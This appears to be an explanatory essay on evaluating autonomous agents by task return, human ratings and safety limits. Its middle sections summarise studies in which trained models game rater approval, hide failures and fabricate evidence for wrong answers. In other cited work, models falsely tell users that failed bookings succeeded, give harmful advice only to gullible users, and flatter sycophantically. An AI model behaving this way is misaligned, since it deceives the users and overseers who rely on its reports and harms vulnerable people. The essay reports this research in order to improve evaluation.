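Waymo's benchmark is the cheapest for testing another agent, because experts have already rated about 6,000 plans for the validation and test scenes and a new system needs no further ratings. A new Minecraft agent needs new comparisons at about $5 each, although researchers can reuse the published videos of the 17 earlier agents to compare it against. Qian and colleagues needed only 30 people because they compared two methods on short, clear instructions. A study of subtler behaviour or rare accidents would need many more people.

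Waymo's formula gives the same plan the same score every time, which makes it very convenient for comparing systems. But this consistency covers only the arithmetic. Another group of experts might choose different plans to rate or deduct different amounts, which would affect every system. The BASALT organisers estimated their ranking from many separate judgements, so they could see how uncertain it was.

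In all three evaluations, an agent can make up for a safety failure by doing well elsewhere. A Minecraft rater can forgive damage to the village if the house is good enough. A driving system can offset a disastrous plan with slightly better plans in other scenes. A rescue agent can enter a hazardous zone and still get a decent overall rating for delivering supplies in the right order. Replacing return with human judgement therefore does not remove the trade-off between progress and harm, and an evaluator would still need a separate limit on safety cost.

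## When do human ratings mislead?

Suppose an agent installs software and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Raters who see every result give 5 for a success and 1 for a failure, so the agent's average rating is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

Now suppose the error messages stop reaching the raters. They still see the successes and give them 5, but a failed run leaves only a blank screen. With nothing else to go on, they give it the agent's usual 3.4, and the average becomes

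0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 4.36

The agent succeeds exactly as often as before, but its rating has risen by almost a full point.

This calculation assumes that the raters do not suspect what a blank screen means. If they think it hides a failure with probability q and a success otherwise, they rate it 5 − 4q, and the average rating across all episodes is 5 − 1.6q. The blank-screen rating of 3.4 in the example corresponds to q = 0.4, the agent's ordinary failure rate. If raters are 90 per cent sure that a blank screen means failure, the average is still 3.56, and it returns to 3.4 only if they are certain.

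### Hidden failures and needless reassurance

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of a run, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the run by its expected return given that belief. An agent trained on these judgements learns to make its runs look good to the rater.

Human ratings can mislead in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the agent gets higher ratings by making raters overestimate its performance more. In overjustification, the agent makes raters underestimate its performance less, but does worse at its task as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

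Both problems can arise in one of their examples, where an agent has to install a software package. A failed installation puts an error message in the log. A successful installation leaves no message, and neither does skipping the installation. The agent can also switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues treat this case algebraically, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a success with a silent log is worth 5, a success with the long log 4, and a failure or a skipped job 1, and that nine attempts in ten succeed. A sceptical rater thinks a silent log means success half the time, and a trusting rater thinks it does nine times in ten.

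| What the agent does | True average | Sceptical rater's average | Trusting rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.24 |
| Installs with the long log | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Skips the installation | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The sceptical rater prefers the agent with the long log, and the trusting rater prefers the one that never tries to install anything. Neither prefers the agent that installs quietly, although it is the best of the three. Skipping the job always gets a higher rating than installing quietly, because the two look the same when the installation succeeds and only an attempt can produce a visible error. Telling raters to be more suspicious would therefore only shift their preference from an agent that does nothing to one whose long log wastes their time.

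Lang and colleagues proved that if the raters' favourite policy is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. On average, the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the raters' overestimates minus their underestimates. The raters' favourite looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap is larger. Raters must therefore overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

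In principle, researchers can correct for what raters believe about the parts they cannot see. When Lang and colleagues did this in four small tests with simulated raters, the agent learned the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck, while standard training failed in all four. But the correction requires knowing what each rater believes, and even then some ratings fit several reward functions. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing cheap ratings of partial views with a few expensive ratings of complete ones, which seems more practical for evaluation.

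Ratings can mislead even when the agent has not learned to hide anything. The assistive robot arm got generous ratings because the camera was too far away to show contact with the patient. Training on ratings, or choosing the highest-rated of many agents, makes the problem worse because it favours agents whose failures happen to be out of sight. The problem will probably matter more as agents take on longer jobs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result to agents whose evaluators lack the time to check a full trajectory.

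### Approval without correctness

Raters can also approve a wrong answer when they have all the evidence in front of them. In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval, then had people judge the results. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method of training on people's judgements that Christiano and colleagues established. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used small language models that are several generations old.

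In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell when these judgments were wrong.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
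|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models produced more believable fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3 per cent of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

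A later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how the models had been trained. The code cut the stories short, and in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The program that calculated the reward never received the story. When a model cannot work out the answer and the reward program cannot check it, the model has little to learn except how to sound convincing.

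Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they trained the newer model on truncated stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story made a large difference. They found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

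The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Its results about the evaluators are more reliable because the faults affected the training rather than the judging. Evaluators who had three minutes and the full text of the story approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. Anyone who relies on quick ratings has the same problem, whatever the source of the persuasive answers.

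### Ratings given before the outcome

Newer work finds a similar gap when people rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model acted as the customer, chose what to buy and rated the service.

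The researchers also scored how well each customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 scores 0.8.

Training a chatbot on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation raised their satisfaction, but the customers' average score fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. Customers who rated the chatbot this early were predicting how the purchase would turn out, based on information the chatbot had given them.

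Liang and colleagues then let the simulated customers see a likely outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot. When the chatbot was trained on these later ratings, satisfaction and the customers' scores rose together. In an online study, real people were also more satisfied and better off with chatbots trained this way. These results are a reason to delay ratings where possible, for example by asking passengers to judge a route on arrival. Delay is harder in medicine, where a patient may not know for months whether a treatment worked.

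*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. Misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and true statements that left a false impression. People may therefore give an answer a perfect rating partly because its wording hides its weaknesses.

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it so flattering that it endorsed a user's claim to be God, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the update, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences towards answers that agree with them carries over into the learned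 reward and then into the model's behaviour.

### Users who are easy to manipulate

An agent that knows something about its raters can please each one differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, users asked the model to book things like flights and restaurant tables, but the booking system always returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This is a clear case of deceptive inflation, because users couldn't see the failure when they rated the model.

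In another setting, users described personal problems, and the model had notes about each user's character. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2 per cent were gullible and preferred a model that encouraged their harmful plans. The model learned to identify the gullible users and harm only them. The researchers tested it on a man who had been shouting at his staff and his wife, using two versions of the notes. When the notes described the man as independent, the model praised him for admitting the problem and offered to look into its causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him to assert his dominance.

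The average rating does not show this, because the gullible users were pleased with what they got. An outside expert would rate these conversations lower, but would have to find them first. If an expert reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that none of them involves a gullible user is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and sometimes better.

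All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed the gullible ones to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. Paid raters are harder to target because a model normally has no information about them. An evaluator can keep this advantage by hiding the raters' identities from the agent and by using raters whose feedback played no part in its training.

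### Advice that resembles the rater's own

The ratings discussed so far were too high, but ratings can also be too low if raters mark down an agent for solving a problem well in a way they would not have chosen. Researchers in air traffic control have studied a related concept called strategic conformance, which is how closely a system's apparent way of solving problems matches the person's own.

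*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment with 16 experienced air traffic controllers, first reported in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013). The controllers first solved simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close unless one of them turned or changed speed. About three weeks later, they saw the same conflicts in a disguised form, along with advice that seemed to come from an automated system. Half of the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's solution that was different but also worked.

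Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also agreed more strongly with their own solutions and responded to them about a second faster. None reported recognising the replays.

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, so a rejection is often weak evidence about the quality of the advice. METR's adjustment for maintainers who also rejected human-written code works here too. The controllers accepted 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions and 75.0% of their own, so they accepted their colleagues' solutions about three quarters as often.

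Controllers also accepted advice more often in heavier traffic (74.6 per cent) than in lighter traffic (57.0 per cent). Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. If so, acceptance may be highest when a second opinion on the advice would be most useful.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) found a smaller effect in a follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Nine trainees accepted 77.8 per cent of advice based on their own solutions and 66.7 per cent of advice based on other people's. With only 36 pieces of advice, the difference was not statistically significant. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

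The experienced controllers also rated identical advice as somewhat safer, and closer to what they would have done, when the researchers said it came from a human. With so few people, this only hints at a bias against machines. Evaluators can easily remove the risk by not telling raters who or what produced the behaviour.

Neither experiment tested whether controllers reject better advice, because the colleagues' solutions were workable but not known to be better. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, came closer to testing this. It analysed results from 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Some of the advice came from a reinforcement learning agent trained to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible. The rest came from sources that imitated either the individual controller or the whole group.

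In one Italian scenario, air traffic controllers agreed with the reinforcement learning agent's advice more than with advice modelled on their own habits, but in one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed with the agent's advice least. The agent's settings differed between the two countries. In Italy it turned aircraft early and slightly, aiming to keep them 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it acted later and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles.

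Controllers generally responded better to the agent when its target distance was close to the one they normally used. Explaining the advice in more detail did not help on average, and may have worsened the responses of controllers who preferred a different distance by making the disagreement easier to see.

The agent was optimal only by its own reward function, which left out slow pilots and changes in the wind. A controller who wants a wider margin may be allowing for these, so the preference is not necessarily a bias against the optimal solution. Similarly, when doctors reject a learned treatment policy, they may be biased against it or may be considering something its reward function left out. The studies are fairly good evidence that people favour solutions like their own, but they do not show how often this leads them to reject something better.

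To test whether raters penalize unfamiliarity itself, researchers would need advice that is unfamiliar but better by a measure the raters accept. Until then, evaluators can ask raters two separate questions, "Is this safe?" and "Is this how you would do it?" If an agent scores well on safety but poorly on familiarity, the raters may be objecting only to its style.

### Harm that is too rare to see

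Suppose an agent does serious harm in one run out of 10,000, and raters watch clips of 300 complete runs chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them shows the harm is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

So 97 per cent of the time, perfectly attentive raters with a clear view will see no harm at all.

An evaluator who sees 300 clean clips can rule out only harm rates above about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were 1 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of drawing 300 clean clips, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A fleet of cars that makes 10,000 trips a day could therefore still have up to about 100 harmful trips a day.

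As a rule of thumb, if n clips show no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clips without a failure. At $5 per rating, roughly what the Minecraft competition paid for a comparison, this would cost $150,000 for a single agent.

Small samples also make it hard to rank agents by safety. Suppose one agent does harm in one run out of 10,000 and another in one out of 1,000. If raters watch 300 runs of each, they have a 72 per cent chance of seeing no harm from either. They would then probably choose on speed or smoothness, and could easily prefer the agent that does harm ten times as often.

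These figures assume that raters recognise every harm they see. If they notice only half, the rate of harm could still be as high as 2 per cent after 300 apparently clean clips. If the harm doesn't show in the clips, as with the failed bookings, no number of clips will reveal it. The calculation also assumes that the clips are a fair sample of how people will use the agent. A model that misleads only gullible users would look harmless in any number of conversations with other people.

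Average return can also miss a harm this rare. The harm barely changes the expected return, and there is a 97 per cent chance that it never occurs in a test of 300 runs. But designers can often run an agent 30,000 times in a simulator without paying anyone to watch, and have the computer count the harmful events as a safety cost. This helps only if the simulator can reproduce the harm and the designers have programmed the computer to count it.

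Human ratings can be much more informative if the evaluator chooses the clips deliberately. Suppose the harm happens only in situations that arise in one run out of 1,000, and in a tenth of those, or one run in 10,000 overall. If raters are shown 30 clips of these situations, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one shows the harm. Waymo's benchmark uses rare driving situations in a similar way. But the evaluator has to know which situations to choose, and someone who had never considered gullible users would have no reason to pick out their conversations.

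## Should human judgement be the primary measure of an autonomous agent?

Task return and human ratings can both rank a dangerous agent highest. Which should be the primary measure depends on what each does better, and on whether the primary measure is used to rank agents, approve them for release or check other scores.

### The case for human judgement

One argument for human judgement is that no formula can capture some goals. Suppose a hospital robot prepares two doses for a patient. Drugs A and B both work, but mixing them is dangerous, so the robot may give AA or BB but never AB or BA. Its reward depends only on which dose it is preparing and which drug it chooses. It gets a₁ or b₁ for the first dose and a₂ or b₂ for the second, so

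return(AA) + return(BB) = a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ = return(AB) + return(BA)

Whatever numbers the designer picks, the two safe policies can't both have a higher return than both dangerous ones. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a general theorem of this kind from 2021. If the reward depends only on the current situation, every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no reward function can separate from the unacceptable ones.

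The robot's designer can avoid this problem by counting the first drug as part of the situation, then subtracting a point for mixing drugs. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also notes that a reward function exists for any single policy that chooses actions based on the current situation. The function gives +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and −1 otherwise. But to write this function, the designer must already know the right action in every situation.

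*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which a reward function can express a person's preferences. Most of them require consistency. For example, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes, and must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals that people consider incommensurable, as when no saving of time could justify any risk to a child's life.

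Return is limited by being a single number, but so is a rating from 1 to 5, and the rater has to make the same trade-off to choose it. The argument therefore supports keeping several scores more than replacing return with ratings. A more modest argument, that many goals are hard to write down, is more convincing, and it is why the BASALT organisers chose human evaluation.

People can also notice harms that nobody listed in advance. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to schedule a meeting about an employee's departure. If the agent puts the reason for the meeting in the title of a shared calendar invitation, everyone who can see the calendar can learn of the resignation. A program that checked only the time, the room and the attendees would record a success, but a colleague would probably see the problem at once.

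However, once someone has noticed a harm, a designer can add it to the list. Li and colleagues described the harmful actions for each of 110 office tasks so that a language model could look for them in every run. People are therefore most useful for discovering new kinds of harm, which a program can often count afterwards.

The third argument is about who gets to decide. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on theories of democracy in which the public should have input into decisions that affect it. A pedestrian bears some of the risk of a self-driving car without having agreed to it, and a designer can write the car's reward function without asking any pedestrians.

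This is a good reason to give people a say in the limits, but they can have that say without watching clips. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites a limit that Chauncey Starr, an early writer on technological risk, recommended for nuclear power. Starr wanted the risk to be no higher than what people normally accept in daily life, or about one death per 10,000 people per year. In a city of a million people, that would allow up to 100 deaths a year. Residents can argue about that number at a public meeting, and engineers can then check a fleet of cars against it. A few dozen paid raters can produce thousands of ratings, but they may not represent anyone who lives near the road.

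### The case for return

Return is easy to compute once a simulator and a reward function exist. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares learning algorithms on a scale that would be very expensive with human raters. One human judgement per training run would cost about $800,000 at the Minecraft competition's price of about $5 per comparison. Return is much harder to obtain outside simulators, as the sepsis research shows.

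Return is also repeatable. The same trajectory and reward function always give the same number, whereas a tired rater may give a 3 to behaviour they would otherwise rate 4. Repeating a whole experiment is harder, as Castro (2025) explains in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. In Atari games where the player has several lives, two common software libraries end the episode by default when the agent loses one, while two others continue it. This setting can greatly affect an agent's performance. Repeating a test also won't reveal an error in the reward function, because the same error occurs each time.

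The third advantage of return is that researchers in different places can use it to compare agents. Castro shows, however, that the ranking of two well-known algorithms can change with the choice of games. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* measures how often a similar change occurs with 57 control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 25 per cent of selections that contained ten datasets and about 15 per cent of those that contained 20.

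A change in the reward function can also upset a comparison. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, studied Meta-World, the benchmark in which a robot arm opens drawers and presses buttons. Its original reward functions had given way to new ones without proper documentation, and later papers compared results from the two versions. McLean and colleagues retrained three methods on both versions of a ten-task set. The table gives success rates in per cent:

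| Method | Published result | Retrained on old rewards | Retrained on new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

SM ranks last in the published results but first in both fair comparisons, though only just ahead of MOORE on the new rewards. Its published result almost exactly matches its result on the old rewards, which were harder to learn from, while the other two published results are closer to those on the new rewards. Two returns are comparable only if they come from the same reward function, tasks and settings.

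### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Even a shared reward function can favour one side. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses the same food-and-water grid game as Muslimani and colleagues. The true goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but designers often add other rewards, such as points for drinking, because a thirsty agent can't eat.

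Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents achieved the true goal. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.07, on the same scale as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, so a function's rank with one discount factor was almost no help in predicting its rank with the other.

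They also tried 107 reward functions with four learning algorithms. Agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, agents trained with DDQN spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over all of training, while those trained with A2C averaged 107.

Practitioners also overfit reward functions. The researchers asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the game. They could check for overfitting in 22 cases, and found it in 15 (68 per cent). Each of these 15 people had tried and abandoned a reward function that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than their final choice.

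Comparisons based on a tuned reward function are unfair. Suppose a team adjusts the rewards until its new algorithm learns well, then trains an older algorithm on the same rewards and reports a lower return. The older algorithm might have done just as well if the team had spent as long adjusting the rewards for it. The same problem arises when researchers remove one part of an algorithm to see if it matters. The return may fall only because they tuned the rewards with that part in place.

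Fifty-three per cent of the practitioners also chose rewards that failed to express the task in some layouts of the grid. Most had judged how good each situation was on its own and forgotten that the agent would add the rewards up. One gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the policy that earned the most reward was to stay at the water and drink forever.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward function to state the problem and another to help the agent learn. Researchers can then tune the second freely and compare agents only on the first, which stays fixed. This largely answers the charge of unfairness, so the finding is a strong argument against comparing agents by their training rewards but a weak one for replacing return with ratings. Booth and colleagues judged every agent by an automatic count of steps without hunger. However, they tested only one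 simple game, and they point out that the true goal is hard to specify in many tasks.

### Disagreement among raters

If human judgement takes priority, developers have to decide whose judgement to use. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) calls disagreement about safety pervasive and distinguishes three sources. Depending on the source, developers may need to clarify the instructions, refine the safety policy or allow for different values.

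When people rate a driving agent, one rater may misread the question as being about comfort, which better instructions would fix. Two others may disagree about whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, because the policy doesn't cover this case. Another two may understand everything the same way and still disagree about how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk. More instructions won't settle that last disagreement, and *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing view that researchers should preserve such differences instead of averaging them out as noise.

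An average rating also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose 90 passengers rate a car 5 out of 5 and ten cyclists, who have all felt it pass too close, rate it 1. The average is 4.6. With equal numbers of passengers and cyclists, it would be 3. The car is the same in both cases, so an evaluator should report the two groups separately.

The group that gives the lowest ratings need not always decide the result, because someone who opposes all self-driving cars might give every one of them a 1. Evaluators can check for this by mixing in clips of careful human drivers without saying which are which, as METR did with the human-written code it sent to maintainers. If cyclists rate the human drivers 4 and the automated car 1, they probably object to how the car drives.

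Experts disagree as well. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and four language models judged whether a medical AI had responded appropriately. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. They would have seemed less lenient to a developer who compared them only with the other clinician.

Who should rate an agent depends on what is being rated. Passengers can judge comfort and a driving examiner can judge hazards. But cyclists should have a say in how much risk they must accept, and an examiner's training gives no special authority over that.

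### What "primary" could mean

If the primary measure is the score used to rank agents, the case for human judgement is fairly weak. Ratings are expensive, and disagreement among raters easily hides small differences between good agents. Yu, Wu and Ke also argue in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* that relying on human judgement may confine agents to behaviour that people already understand. A fixed reward function is usually better for ranking if people accept that it describes the task. For tasks without such a function, such as taking a scenic picture, ratings may be the best way to rank agents.

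The case for giving human reviewers a veto over release is stronger. A reviewer who sees an agent announce a resignation in a calendar title doesn't need to decide whether that agent is better than another, because one well-founded objection is enough. A veto also gives people who bear the risk some power over it. But the absence of an objection is much weaker evidence, since even 300 clean clips can't rule out a harm rate of nearly 1 per cent. Reviewers should therefore be able to stop a release, but their approval alone shouldn't be enough to permit one.

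A veto can also block safe actions. The intensive care physicians in the simulated ward stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations as well as most of the unsafe ones. If a veto comes with a reason that other people can check, a developer can at least tell whether the person was responding to a real hazard or acting out of habit.

The best-supported role for human judgement is as the standard for checking automatic scores. A reward function cannot show that its designer chose the wrong numbers, so someone has to compare its scores with what people want. *CogEvol* (2026) did this for a program that generates educational web pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic reward averaged 0.54 and human ratings of the same pages averaged 0.25. Such a reward could still rank pages correctly, but it would be a poor basis for approving them, because a pass mark of 0.5 would be far more lenient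 than it looked.

Even in this role, human judgement is the standard for what is desirable, not for what happened. People, including patients, should decide how much force from the assistive robot arm is acceptable, but a force sensor should be used to measure how hard it pressed.

### A safety limit before return

One way to combine the measures is to set a limit on safety cost and rank the agents that stay within it by return. Agents that exceed the limit rank below them, ordered by how far they exceed it, and cannot be released however well they score.

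A limit would change the ranking of the three invented drivers, Fast, Middle and Careful, which spent 60, 20 and 0 steps on the grass:

| Most steps allowed on grass | Within the limit | Full ranking | Rank agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | All three | Fast, Middle, Careful | −1 |
| 30 | Middle and Careful | Middle, Careful, Fast | 0.33 |
| 10 | Careful | Careful, Middle, Fast | 1 |

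With a limit of 10, the fourth driver would come first. It cut one corner with two steps on the grass and had a return of 2,498, ahead of Careful's 2,400. If the grass represents a pavement with people on it, the limit should be 0, and those people have a good claim to help set it.

It also matters whether the limit applies to an average or to every run. A car that stays on the road in 29 episodes and spends 300 steps on the grass in the thirtieth would meet an average limit of 10 steps per episode. Li and colleagues use a stricter test, which an agent passes only if it does nothing unsafe in any of five attempts at a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro had at least one safe attempt on 51.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 46.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But DeepSeek was safe in all five attempts on only 9.1 per cent of tasks, and Gemini on 23.6 per cent, so the stricter test reversed their order.

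Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, build a limit into the score for each task:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Here robustness measures how well the agent recovers from technical errors, and α and β are weights that add up to 1. Safety falls to 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action, so completing the task cannot make up for breaking a rule. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, an agent that completes half the task without breaking a rule and recovers from every error scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that completes the whole task but deletes a protected file scores 0.

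This protection works only within a task. An agent that scores 1 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, where it broke a rule, averages 0.9. That beats an agent that scores 0.85 on every task and never breaks a rule. A score of 0 also doesn't distinguish an agent that did damage from one that did nothing. An evaluator who cares about either difference has to report violations separately.

Yu and colleagues apply a similar idea to training. Their method compares trajectories first by how many pass-fail tests they pass, and uses graded scores only to break ties. In one task, a simulated walker had to run upright with its torso above a certain height. The usual reward function gave height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the agent trained on it stayed upright but didn't keep its torso high enough. The agent trained with tests met both requirements and ran as fast as the other agent, although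 its movement was less steady.

Ranking agents by the number of tests they pass can put an unsafe agent above a safer one. For example, a car that passes the tests for comfort and punctuality but hits someone would beat a car that passes only the collision test, by two tests to one. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the safety tests first and using the others only to break ties.

### Separate scores and targeted review

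Any combined score hides some information, so it makes sense to publish return, safety cost and ratings side by side. Readers who disagree with the evaluator's limit can then apply their own. Kazantzidis and colleagues also report how much work their method requires from the person giving feedback.

A safety score needs a completion score beside it. In BARC-Bench, an agent can avoid a violation by stopping to ask the user, so one that always asks would be perfectly safe and of little use. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, calculate a safe rate for agents that use software tools:

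safe rate = safe runs / (safe runs + unsafe runs)

The safe rate leaves out runs that failed for technical reasons without doing anything unsafe. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, an agent fails in 80 this way, is safe in 18 and is unsafe in two. Its safe rate is 90 per cent, higher than that of an agent that finishes all 100 runs and is safe in 88. Chen and colleagues say that their measure doesn't cover reliability, but a reader who saw only the safe rates could easily pick the wrong agent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, labels incomplete or misdirected actions separately so that incompetence isn't mistaken for caution.

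Since people can't review everything, they should spend most of their time on cases where the scores conflict, such as a drive with a high return and a high safety cost, or one that passengers liked but a hazard detector flagged. Disagreement between automatic judges can also help identify cases to review. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which used two language models to mark answers to riddles, found that people disagreed more often about the answers on which the models disagreed.

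Agreement between automatic judges is less reassuring. The two models in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors, and both were lenient towards the strongest systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 errors that one automatic judge made with high confidence. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three other judges was the same wrong answer. Adding more judges of the same kind therefore does little to correct errors they share.

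Reviewers also need to check a random sample of runs where the scores agree, because every score can miss the same harm. Suppose an agent has 10,000 runs and the scores conflict in 500 of them. Reviewers check all 500, plus a random 100 of the remaining 9,500. If 1 per cent of those remaining runs (95 runs) contain a harm that every score missed, the reviewers have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one, compared with no chance if they check only the conflicting runs.

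### Model judges checked against people

Human judgement can be extended with less effort if people rate a sample of runs, check that a language model gives similar verdicts, and let the model judge the rest. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way for BARC-Bench, published in October 2026. Three people reviewed 300 runs from two agents, which each attempted 30 tasks five times. Pairs of reviewers agreed on average 93.3 per cent of the time, and the model matched the majority verdict 90.0 per cent of the time.

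These figures suggest that the judge agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with one another. However, the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts alongside the runs, which may have made their answers more like the judge's and more like each other's. Li and colleagues then used the reviewers' feedback to improve the judge, so the 90.0 per cent applies to the earlier version.

Chen and colleagues ran a better-controlled check. Two people labelled 216 runs without seeing the automatic verdicts and agreed on 210. The model judge matched 202 of those 210, or 96.2 per cent. That figure excludes the six runs on which the two people disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. If all six count against the judge, the figure falls to 93.5 per cent.

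High agreement can also hide a one-sided judge. Suppose 10 per cent of runs are unsafe and a judge approves everything. It agrees with people 90 per cent of the time and misses every unsafe run. Researchers therefore often correct for chance, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) does, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

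For the judge that approves everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.9, so κ = 0. An evaluator should also report separately how many unsafe runs the judge approved and how many safe runs it rejected, since approving an unsafe run is usually much worse.

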